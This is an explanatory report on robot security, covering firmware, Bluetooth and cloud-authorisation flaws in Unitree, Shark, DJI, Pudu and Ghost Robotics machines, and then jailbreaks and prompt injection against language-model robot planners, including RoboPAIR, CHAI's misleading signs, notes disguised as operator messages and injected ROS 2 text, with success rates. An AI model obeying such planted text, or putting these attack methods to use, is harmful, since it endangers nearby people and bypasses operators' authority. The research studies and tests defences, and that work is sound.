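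INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers the network attack. A connection to the robot's internal messages required no authentication, and any program on the robot could read a secret key. The robot's chat service also accepted uploads of reference material without properly checking where the files would be saved. An attacker on the same network could combine these faults to run their own file as root. Like the GEEKCon attack, this one went through the robot's AI features, but it exploited faults in the ordinary software around the language model instead of using prompt injection.

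The Bluetooth attack is closer to UniPwn, and comparing the two gives some idea of what Unitree had changed. Laflamme's G1 still accepted its first set-up messages from any nearby device without pairing, but a stranger could no longer use a published key to go further. The robot sent its secret key only in an encrypted form that Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The idea was sound, but the service would decrypt the key for any valid Unitree account, even if its holder didn't own the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that the accounts were free.

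The cloud service authenticated requests but did not check whether the sender was authorised to make them. Shark's robot vacuums had a related weakness that let one machine's cloud credentials work on other owners' machines.

With the key, an attacker could reach the robot's Wi-Fi settings. The software there had a buffer overflow, so it accepted more data than it had reserved memory for, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory. Laflamme used this to gain root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) also lists a fault in how the Wi-Fi script handled text. The findings came almost a year after UniPwn and concerned the same part of the set-up process. Unitree had put better protection in front of the Wi-Fi software, but the software still did not properly check the data that got through.

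INCIBE says the Bluetooth attack needs no pairing or credentials. The robot itself requires neither, but the description is misleading for the attack as a whole because Laflamme's route also needed a Unitree account.

Paganini quotes Laflamme's list of what an attacker could do with this control. The list includes spying through the cameras and microphones, making the robot say obscene things in public, replacing its AI models and disabling collision detection. Laflamme presents these as possible consequences, not as test results. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) and could injure someone if its collision detection were disabled.

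### What "wormable" means in these cases

Reports called UniPwn wormable, meaning able to spread from machine to machine without human help, and later used the same word for UniBLEed. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that one G1 passes the attack to the next "and so on indefinitely."

Published evidence of spread between robots is limited. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers who found UniPwn predicted that a compromised robot could use its Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots in range and attack them automatically, but the example they released only rebooted a robot. At GEEKCon, one robot did take over another, but two researchers were running the demonstration, and it is unclear from the accounts how much they did by hand between the two takeovers. Laflamme tested the spread of UniBLEed on two G1 robots in one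 room.

A test with two robots can show that an attack passes from one to another, but not that it continues along a chain, because the second robot has no third one to attack. The missing experiment would need at least three robots, with the researchers leaving the second to find and compromise the third by itself. It would also need repeated trials, since an attack that works once in five attempts spreads very differently from one that works every time.

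A simple formula from the study of epidemics helps to separate what is known from what is not. Let *R* be the average number of further robots that each compromised robot takes over:

*R* = *n* × *v* × *s*

Here *n* is the number of new robots that come within range before someone intervenes, *v* is the share of them that are vulnerable, and *s* is the share of attacks on vulnerable robots that succeed. An outbreak keeps growing only while *R* is above 1. In a hypothetical case where a compromised G1 comes within range of six others, a third of them lack the update, and half the attacks on those succeed, *R* is 1 and the outbreak does not grow. In a room with two robots, *n* is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so Laflamme's test could not have produced a growing outbreak however well the attack worked.

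The success rate, *s*, probably differs between the two Bluetooth attacks. UniPwn relied on built-in keys that were already public, so an attacking robot would not have needed to fetch anything for each new target. But GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the flaw as not automatable, which in its rating scheme means that an attacker could not reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it. This contradicts the finders' statement, and neither is experimental evidence. On the technical description alone, the finders' view seems more likely, because no step in the attack obviously requires a person.

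UniBLEed needed more steps, and each had to work. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the complexity of the Bluetooth attack as high, while VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* rates that of the network attack as low. More importantly, the Bluetooth attack had to obtain a separate key from Unitree's cloud service for each new victim. Unitree could therefore stop the spread without touching any robot by refusing the requests, and it could presumably also have noticed one account asking for the keys to many different machines. A worm that used UniPwn would have had no such central point for Unitree to block.

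The number of robots in range, *n*, depends on where they are. Bluetooth Low Energy typically reaches some tens of metres, and most humanoids have few others that close. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any company. heise online's *39C3* repeats a much higher estimate from Qu and colleagues, that more than 50,000 G1 robots have been sold. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the higher one includes other products, such as robot dogs. Either way, clustering matters more than the worldwide total. A worm would spread far more easily among thirty identical robots in one laboratory or warehouse than among thirty in separate buildings across a city. A compromised robot could also, in principle, walk into range of another, though none of the three disclosures is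 reported to have included this.

Owners have the most control over the vulnerable share, *v*. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says that UniPwn's actual spread would depend on how people configure, update and operate their robots. A Bluetooth worm cannot reach a robot with Bluetooth switched off. But identical robots tend to have identical firmware, so a fleet may be almost entirely vulnerable until its operator updates it.

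The evidence supports calling these flaws potentially wormable. Researchers have shown a takeover passing from one robot to another, and further spread is technically plausible, but the reports don't describe any test in which the takeover kept spreading on its own.

### Which fixes anyone has checked

Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May 2026, and Unitree added the missing ownership check in July. Unitree made the change on its own servers, so it took effect for everyone without an update to the robots. Laflamme said in his August disclosure that the change breaks the exact attack he had demonstrated, including the version that spread between robots. To use the cloud route, an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key they already have. Keys collected before July could therefore still be useful unless Unitree has replaced them.

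The ownership check does not repair the robot's own software or stop the network attack, which did not need the cloud service to release a key. Fixing those flaws requires new firmware. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not find a confirmed fixed version in the Unitree guidance available to it and asked the company for one. On 4 December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not checked it himself, and the article does not mention anyone else who had.

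The discoverer has confirmed one fix, but the evidence for the other comes only from reports. The second may well work. Unitree took the disclosure seriously and, according to Paganini, paid Laflamme $5,000, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the network one. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his total at $6,700. But on the Go2, a firmware update had stopped a particular demonstration while leaving the faulty code reachable by another route, and only an independent test would rule that out here.

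An update also may not rescue a robot that an attacker already controls. Makris warned in 2025 that hidden software could block new firmware. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that outsiders could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update without a robot rejecting it. This appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. If this is still true, the version number on a robot's screen is weak evidence of what software it is running.

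Confirmed fixes are less common across the robot industry than in AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacking conference launched a public database of flaws. About half of its robot records (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of its records on AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have fixes that nobody has documented.

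OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another shell command injection flaw in the Go2, published on 24 October 2026, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks. It affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, which are numbered lower than the 1.1.13 release from February. The flaw may therefore be an old one that was only recently reported, and it does not show that Unitree is still making the same mistake in new code.

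### Interfaces left open for developers

The robotics engineer Lin Yipei offered Qiao an explanation for the robots' open interfaces. About 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumer uses in 2024. Manufacturers often shipped such robots with remote login and direct control of the hardware to make testing and rapid changes easier. Makers of mature products such as cars normally switch these functions off before sale. A robot moved from a laboratory to a shopping centre keeps its open interfaces, and people other than its developers are then in range.

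This accounts well for some of the flaws, particularly the Go2's unauthenticated DDS channel, and explains why Laflamme expected the EDU version to stay open. A university that buys a G1 EDU wants to replace its walking software and read its internal messages, and would complain if an update prevented that. Unitree could keep those functions and still require proof that the user owns the robot, such as a password unique to each machine or a physical switch that enables developer mode. Either would inconvenience a laboratory only slightly, though an attacker who took over an authorised developer's laptop could still get past a password.

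Developers' needs explain much less about the other flaws. Nobody doing research on a robot benefits from a key that outsiders can use on other people's robots, or from Wi-Fi software that runs hidden commands as root. The cloud service's missing ownership check did not help developers either, since the check would not have limited what they could do with their own robots. These flaws look more like the result of building a product quickly with very few security staff. Qiao reports that Unitree set up a security department only in the second half of 2025, when it was already selling robots in large numbers, and that Deep Robotics and another Chinese maker, EngineAI, still had none that December.

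## Robots that obeyed the wrong sender: vacuums, service robots and a patrol robot

The cloud services that carry messages to and from SharkNinja's and DJI's robot vacuums had a flaw much like Unitree's missing ownership check. A stranger could send false commands to a Shark vacuum from beyond Bluetooth range or earshot, because the commands arrived through SharkNinja's own cloud service, as genuine ones would.

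### How a Shark vacuum gets its orders

In July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 disclosed that credentials taken from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* and Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) describe how the system worked. SharkNinja runs its connected vacuums through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which divides its data centres into geographical regions. A command passes through four steps.

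1. The sender connects to a message broker, a program that receives messages and passes them on. It presents a certificate, which is a digital identity document, and uses a matching secret key to prove that the certificate is its own.
2. The broker consults the policy attached to that certificate. The policy lists the topics, or named channels, that the sender may read and write.
3. If the policy allows the message, the broker delivers it to a document that AWS keeps for the receiving vacuum, which holds its settings and any waiting commands. Malwarebytes compares this document to a private inbox.
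4. The receiving vacuum reads the document and acts on it. One part of the document could hold operating-system commands, which a program on the vacuum ran with root access.

The main fault was in the second step. SharkNinja's policy should have limited each certificate to its own vacuum's inbox, but it let some certificates write to any Shark inbox in the region. The table compares the permissions a sender should have had with the ones it actually had.

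| Sender | Recipient | Correct permission | Actual permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum A | Its own inbox | Allow | Allowed |
| Vacuum A | Vacuum B, in a stranger's home in the same region | Refuse | Allowed |
| Vacuum A | Vacuum C, in another region | Refuse | Refused |
| A computer with no certificate | Vacuum A | Refuse | Refused |

In the second row, the broker correctly authenticated the message using vacuum A's credentials, then let it through to vacuum B because the policy allowed that. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security company Finite State, calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). He says that designers often mistakenly trust a sender broadly once it has proved its identity.

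The successful authentication showed only that the sender had vacuum A's secret key, which tokay0 had copied out of the machine. The broker could not distinguish the vacuum from a computer using its key.

In a region with *n* vacuums, the correct policy allows *n* pairs of sender and recipient, because each vacuum may write only to itself. The broad policy lets a vacuum write to all *n*, so if every vacuum had it, there would be *n*² pairs. For 1.5 million vacuums, that is more than 2 trillion pairs instead of 1.5 million. The real number was lower because not every Shark certificate had the broad policy, but an attacker needs only one certificate that does to write to all *n* vacuums.

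Vacuum B could not easily detect a problem, because it took its orders from its inbox and the message had arrived there through the proper service. The broker was acting as a confused deputy. If vacuum B had required its owner's signature on each command and checked it itself, the broker's mistake would not have been enough to make it carry out the command. A later section covers such schemes.

The vacuum ran operating-system commands from the cloud by design, so this was not shell command injection in the narrow sense, where data is wrongly executed as a command. This design made the policy error much more serious. If the inbox had accepted only a few fixed instructions, such as "start cleaning" and "return to dock", the same error would have let strangers start each other's vacuums, but not take over the computers inside them.

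### What tokay0 controlled and what he only counted

To get the first certificate, tokay0 had to take apart a vacuum he had bought. He then used the certificate to run commands on a second vacuum he owned, a different model called the Shark IQ Robot Vacuum XL. Tom's Hardware reports that he obtained a live feed from its camera. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* reports that he also controlled its movement, and that the vacuums he tested kept maps of the home and stored the Wi-Fi password unencrypted. He withheld the attack code when he published.

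One vacuum's credentials made another vacuum act, but both belonged to the same owner. The remaining evidence comes from observing traffic. Over 24 hours in one AWS region, tokay0 recorded more than 10.5 million messages and 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) gave a response linked to the command feature.

Accounts differ on how he obtained those responses. Tom's Hardware and Rogerson say the vacuums replied to a command probe, which suggests that he sent them something. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says that he observed the vacuums communicating with the cloud and did not test them individually. The difference matters ethically because a probe would have involved hundreds of thousands of strangers' machines. It has less bearing on the size of the problem, since the responses in both accounts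 suggest that these vacuums had the feature that runs commands. Neither account describes him taking control of them.

The figure of 674,000 is therefore an estimate of how many vacuums in that region an attacker might have been able to command. The number with certificates that could command others was even harder to work out, according to tokay0. CyberInsider reports that another Shark vacuum, running older firmware, had stricter permissions, so SharkNinja may have introduced the broad policy during production. A vacuum with a strict certificate could not have been used to attack others, but it could presumably still have been a target, because the broker checked the sender's permissions.

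The total across all regions could be higher, since he watched only one. But a single certificate could not have reached every region, because each certificate works only in its own region.

Unlike the Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots, this attack did not need a worm to reach many machines, because an attacker could use the first certificate to reach every vulnerable vacuum in the region. The attacker would have needed the target's serial number, but the certificate also gave access to other vacuums' traffic, which is how tokay0 counted so many of them.

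Having to take a vacuum apart was only a modest obstacle, since anyone could buy one. it4sec's *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them* recommends the case as an example of why hardware security matters for more than one device. Better protection inside the vacuum would have made the key harder to copy, but SharkNinja could not watch what buyers did with their machines. It is safer to assume that somebody will eventually extract a key, and the policy should ensure that the key gives access to only one inbox.

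### From the March report to the July fix

According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged it on 12 March and told him on 27 April that it was reviewing the report. On 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July, but that date passed without a fix. He published his findings on 13 July, 134 days after reporting the flaw. Researchers commonly give a company 90 days before publishing. Malwarebytes says that SharkNinja had known about the flaw for more than six months, which does not fit these dates.

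According to tokay0, the company also played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it deserved a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. He applied for one himself after the 90 days had passed. In its disclosure policy, SharkNinja promises researchers regular updates until it resolves a problem.

SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, a week after publication, and told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability." Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 also lists the flaw as patched on that date, so the company's statement is not the only evidence of the fix. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

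SharkNinja made the fix in its cloud, as Unitree did with its ownership check, so owners did not have to install anything. The long wait is harder to excuse because narrowing a cloud policy is a much smaller job than updating over a million vacuums. The reports do not mention any change to the program on the vacuums that runs commands with root access. If that program is still there, the vacuums' security depends on the cloud policy staying correct, and anyone who broke into SharkNinja's cloud account could presumably still command them.

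### One token for thousands of DJI vacuums

A few months earlier, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had found a similar fault in the Romo, a vacuum made by the drone company DJI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that Azdoufal only wanted to steer his own Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, identifies the assistant as Claude Code.

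Azdoufal connected using a token, a piece of data that proves a device or user has logged in, from his own vacuum. DJI's servers treated this one token as the owner's credentials for many other machines, according to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. He counted between 6,700 and 7,000 vacuums in about 24 countries. He could watch live video, listen through the microphones and generate floor plans of people's homes.

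Schneier (2026) writes in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* that Azdoufal ended up controlling 7,000 vacuums. The more detailed lists in Particle.news and Tom's Hardware include only things he could see, hear or map. On those lists alone, the Romo case is strong evidence of a privacy failure but weaker evidence of command injection than the Shark case, in which tokay0 ran commands on a second machine. The missing check was much the same in both cases, but a policy can set permission to read another machine's messages separately from permission to send it commands, so a manufacturer may fix one without fixing the other.

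The first step also took less effort in Azdoufal's case, because he did not have to dismantle anything and an AI assistant did much of the technical work. The assistant made the fault easier to find but did not create it, and correct permissions would have stopped Azdoufal with or without its help. Lichtenberg's article nevertheless presents the episode as a sign of the security risks that AI brings.

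DJI says it identified the problem in late January 2026, and it fixed the flaw on its servers in early February. The company had at first said the flaw was already fixed when Azdoufal could still reach thousands of active vacuums. He later received a $30,000 bounty.

Malwarebytes also mentions earlier cases in which attackers made Ecovacs vacuums play obscene messages through their speakers. An attacker could, in principle, use a vacuum in the same way to give spoken commands to a voice assistant in the same room. That would combine a cloud flaw with the loudspeaker attacks covered earlier, but there are no reports of anyone doing it.

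### Pudu's service robots

Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company, makes robots that carry food in restaurants and supplies in hotels and hospitals. In August 2025 a researcher known as BobDaHacker reported that Pudu's management service required a valid login token but did not check whether the holder was allowed to control a particular robot. By this account, an outsider could have changed a robot's tasks, for example by sending a meal to the wrong table. The researcher said that Pudu did not respond to the first reports and fixed the problem after restaurant companies that used the robots heard about it.

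A misdirected robot is mostly a nuisance in a busy restaurant, but in a hospital the same missing check could send medicine to the wrong ward. The researcher is not known to have tried this. The Pudu case is further from machine-to-machine command injection than the Shark case, because the token belonged to a user's account and BobDaHacker did not report using one robot's credentials to command another.

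### A patrol robot with no login

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Its problem was more basic than Shark's, because parts of its control system did not check the sender's identity at all.

Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has published two advisories about the Vision 60 robot. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) describes several flaws, the most serious of which INCIBE rated 9.2 out of 10. That flaw let an attacker's computer impersonate the tablet that controls the robot. The link between the tablet and the robot had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could record genuine traffic, copy it and send any valid command. The robot can be reached over Wi-Fi or a mobile phone network. According to the advisory, it also ran ROS 2 without authentication by default, so anyone who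 got onto its internal network could read all its data.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) covers three more flaws, these in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app.

The first is a missing login. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page, watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and send operational commands, including the emergency stop. The Wi-Fi password may keep strangers out, but it is a weak substitute for a login because it gives every device on the network the same access. A maintenance laptop that only needs to read the battery level could also drive the robot. The October advisory had already reported that researchers found Wi-Fi credentials in an earlier version of the app.

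The second flaw let a person with a modified copy of the app join the real operator's active session with the robot. The intruder could watch the video and issue some commands while the operator stayed connected and unaware. INCIBE describes this control as partial and rates the attack as harder to carry out than the other two.

If two controllers share a session and the robot does not distinguish between them, its records will show one operator giving all the orders. After an accident, that operator could be blamed for a movement that someone else commanded. One remedy is to have the robot accept movement commands from only one authenticated controller at a time and require an explicit handover before another takes over.

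With the third flaw, an attacker on the local network could intercept and alter messages between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control. This is the most worrying of the three flaws for people near the robot, because an operator who saw it behaving strangely might not be able to take over or stop it from the tablet. INCIBE does not say whether the robot halts by itself when it loses its operator. Even if it does, that would not help if the attacker took the operator's place and kept sending commands.

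Researchers reported these findings through INCIBE. The advisories describe what an attacker could do but not the tests behind the findings, and they list no known attacks. They also do not report one Vision 60 attacking another, although a compromised robot on the same unprotected network would have the access needed to exploit the missing-login flaw.

No fix is publicly confirmed. Both advisories state that no solution has been reported, and Modern Robotics & A.I. was still repeating this on 4 December 2026. INCIBE's record of the missing login has not changed since the day it was published. Ghost Robotics may have supplied an update privately to its customers, which would not be surprising for a company that sells to armed forces. But a buyer who relies on public information should assume that the flaws are still there. Discouragingly, the July advisory again describes missing authentication,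 nine months after the first advisory, in what appears from its number to be a much later version of the app.

### What the vulnerability database counts

A group called the Robotic Hacking Community built the database mentioned earlier, in which 127 of 255 robot records had a confirmed fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November 2026, 167 of those records (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing a user to do anything.

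The group also judged that 81 of the robot records could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own assessment and that these are not proven attacks. Of the 1,134 records it assessed, including those on drones and AI software, 897 could be exploited over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware.

The group has published only a brief description of how it chose its records. The database covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, so it reflects what researchers have looked for, found and published. It is not a sample of robots in use, and the figures do not mean that two-thirds of robots can be attacked without a login. Robots that researchers can easily afford, such as Unitree's, are probably overrepresented.

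VicOne, a company that sells robot security, helped to build the group's database. In *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, VicOne calls the group "vendor-neutral" and says it supports the group's work. A security company benefits when robots look insecure. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to have someone without a commercial interest check the selection rules and individual records.

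A count of records is also a poor guide to how many machines each flaw affects. The two advisories on the Vision 60 contain six separately numbered flaws. The Shark flaw had no CVE number when tokay0 published it, although it may have exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums in a single region. Even with a number, it would probably not be among the 167, because the attacker had to present a valid certificate. The DJI flaw would probably be excluded too, because it required a valid token. The group's headline figure covers robots that don't verify who is sending a command, but it leaves out robots that correctly identify the sender and then obey it without checking whether it is authorized to command them.

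## Instructions hidden in what a robot sees or reads

SharkNinja and DJI could have checked who was allowed to command a vacuum because the messages passed through servers they controlled, but nobody controls everything that appears in front of a robot's camera. If the robot's planner can read, any text in view may influence what the robot does next, including text on a poster, a parcel or another machine's screen.

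### How a sign gets mixed up with an order

Many newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model with a formula that, for a single image, amounts to this:

output = *L*(*V*(image), *T*(order))

A vision encoder converts the camera image into numbers, and a tokeniser does the same for the operator's written order. The language model receives both sets of numbers together and writes the plan. The image numbers can encode a sign's text, but they contain no reliable information about who put the sign there or whether that person has any authority over the robot.

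Other robots run text-recognition software first and paste the words it finds into the model's prompt. A sentence from a poster then enters the same stream of text as the supervisor's order, and this has the weakness that David C described.

Designers could also stop the model from reading signs, but reading is one of the reasons to use such a model. A pallet truck has to read bay numbers, and a self-driving car may have to obey a road worker's sign. Burbano and colleagues mention online videos of autonomous vehicles struggling to obey such signs.

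A camera can read text from a robot's screen as it can from paper. A screen suits an attacker better because it can show the text as the target passes and remove it afterwards. Burbano and colleagues include a removable display among the tools an attacker might use, although their physical tests used printed paper. Inserting text into a data feed is easier still because it avoids glare, bad angles and misread letters. Nagaraja and colleagues simulated robots that share a planner and added text directly to a robot's list of observations. They regard their success rates as an upper bound for that reason.

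### RoboPAIR and the difference between a jailbreak and an injection

The best-known early work on language-controlled robots covers a different attack, in which the attacker is the person giving the orders. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wording that makes a robot do things its model would normally refuse. One language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers it. A second model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third scores whether the robot's software could run it. The first model uses both scores to write a new request, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

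The team tested Nvidia's Dolphins self-driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5. For each system, they chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a person, and tried each one five times. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system. Plain requests succeeded in 5 of 35 trials on Dolphins, 1 on the Jackal and 3 on the Go2.

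Dolphins only wrote driving plans for video clips, while a Go2 trial counted only if the robot carried out the action. The search program was hardly necessary. When a model refused and the researchers asked again with fewer details about the purpose, they succeeded in 35, 32 and 34 trials. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots lack protection against even thinly disguised requests. They suggest that refusal is harder to teach to a robot than to a chatbot because harm depends on the surroundings. Walking forward, for example, is dangerous only if somebody is in the way.

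The team shared its findings with the three manufacturers before publishing. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that none replied to requests for comment.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. But this attack still needs different defences from an injected sign. In a jailbreak, the attacker can talk to the robot, and the model fails by not refusing. In an indirect injection, an authorised operator gives a proper order and a third party changes the result. The injected instruction, such as one to use a different bay, may be harmless in itself, so a model that refused every dangerous request could still send the pallet to the wrong place. Authenticating the operator would keep strangers from attempting a jailbreak, but would not stop the robot from following an injected sign.

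### CHAI's misleading signs

Whether a sign works can depend on its colours. In an early example from Burbano and colleagues, a driving model ignored a sign and correctly stopped for pedestrians, but followed the sign when the same word appeared in different colours. Their method, CHAI, therefore automates the search for effective signs. A language model proposes short phrases and tests them on the target model. An optimiser then chooses the phrase and colours that work best across many images, because a real attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see.

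They tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model with downloadable weights, on three tasks. One drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to find a particular police car, and a self-driving car had to respond to a street scene. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's intended answer on images the optimiser had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
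|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes even when no sign was present, so the sign caused only some of its failures. GPT-4o was better at the tasks but easier to mislead, and Burbano and colleagues think it was easier to mislead because it reads better. If they are right, improvements in vision could make robots more vulnerable unless resistance to injection also improves.

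In the police-car attack, the researchers put a false police marking on an ordinary car, and the model identified that car as its target. The attack didn't need an instruction. The model failed on the fifth question from the start of the report, whether a claim is true.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the hazardous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present. In further driving examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also changed the model's decision, so people nearby may not understand a sign that the robot can read.

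For the physical test, the team parked a second robotic vehicle in front of a small robot car, so the correct decision was to stop. They attached a printed sign to the parked vehicle or placed it to one side. GPT-4o wrongly chose to go ahead 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the parked vehicle and 92.5% with the sign at the side. The figures for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These percentages count driving decisions, not collisions, because the team evaluated photographs taken under different lighting and from different positions.

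In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a crash, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. The test is fairly direct evidence that text carried by one robot can change another's decision, although the parked vehicle only held a piece of paper that a person had attached. The difference between GPT-4o's results for the two sign positions was within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that the model gave the text more weight because it was on a machine.

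### Noticing a note and obeying it

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 ordinary notes on a table beneath a robot arm, rather than searching for signs that worked, as CHAI did. They told the planner to place a fruit in the blue basket. They photographed three arrangements of the table, worded the order in three ways and repeated each combination ten times, but didn't move the arm. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the plan.

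How the notes were presented made a large difference. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked on any model. Notes presented as coming from an operator, the control system or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the order. The task differed from the one in CHAI's police car test, where a marking did work. The drone in that test had to work out which car was which, so a marking was relevant evidence. The robot arm already had a destination, so it didn't need the information on a label.

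More detailed orders didn't help. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule never worked with the two simpler orders, but when the operator spelled out the whole rule, they worked in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues think that stating the rule gave the notes a rule to replace.

They also divided each model's failure rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

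GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of its explanations and complied in 76.7% of those cases, so it did both about 27% of the time. Gemini mentioned notes more often (52.1%) but complied less often (56.4%). Qwen mentioned them in 24.2% of its explanations and complied in 20.7% of those cases. Hiding text from a model reduces how often it notices a note, while training it to follow only its operator reduces how often it complies with the notes it notices. The measurement is rough because the researchers searched the explanations for keywords, and a model can process a note without mentioning it.

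### RIPA and the ROS 2 pipeline

The studies of signs tested how a model responds to an image. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) followed text through a complete ROS 2 system to the robot's wheel commands, though only in simulation. The system published recognised text on a ROS 2 topic, a language model chose one of two zones, and another program turned the choice into movement. Dorzhiev tested three types of injection on five models, running each combination 100 times.

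| Model | Open request to drop earlier orders | Text laid out like a system message | Text imitating the model's formatting marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model's size did not predict its resistance. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma failed every time, while two mid-sized models resisted the open request but not the two disguised ones. Dorzhiev suspects that safety training taught the mid-sized models to recognise typical attack phrases but not who may give orders. The comparison covers only one or two models of each size, from different developers, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

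Dorzhiev tested each type of attack with only one text and used settings meant to make the models answer the same way every time. A score of 100% over 100 runs is therefore a precise measure of that text but weak evidence about others of its type. Repetition did matter for DeepSeek, whose answers varied. The injection worked in all five runs of a pilot but in only 61% of the 100 runs. At a 61% success rate, five successes in a row would happen about 8% of the time (0.61⁵). Another 15% of the 100 runs timed out and counted as failed attacks, so the injection worked in about 72% of the runs that finished.

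Those figures come from text alone. Dorzhiev tested the sensor channels less thoroughly. Text-recognition software read the words in five test images correctly, and each spoken version of the attacks worked on DeepSeek in at least 29 of 30 runs.

The third channel was lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One program summarised the readings in words, for example that an obstacle was close on the left, and another added this summary to the model's standing instructions as the current state of the world. When Dorzhiev published fabricated readings, DeepSeek turned or stopped as intended in all 90 runs. In 30 of them it stopped even though the way ahead was clear according to the summary.

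Dorzhiev acknowledges that a perfect score is unsurprising here, because the model had no other information to compare with the readings. An attacker who can publish false lidar data on an unprotected ROS 2 network could also send commands straight to the wheels. But false data is harder to detect, because the robot's own planner issues the movement command and the log shows what looks like a sensible reaction to an obstacle. A hijacked robot that shares its sensor readings could presumably mislead its neighbours in the same way, but Dorzhiev tested only one robot.

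### Filters and the text that robots need

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against their notes. The table shows the share of attacks that still worked.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the model to check its plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
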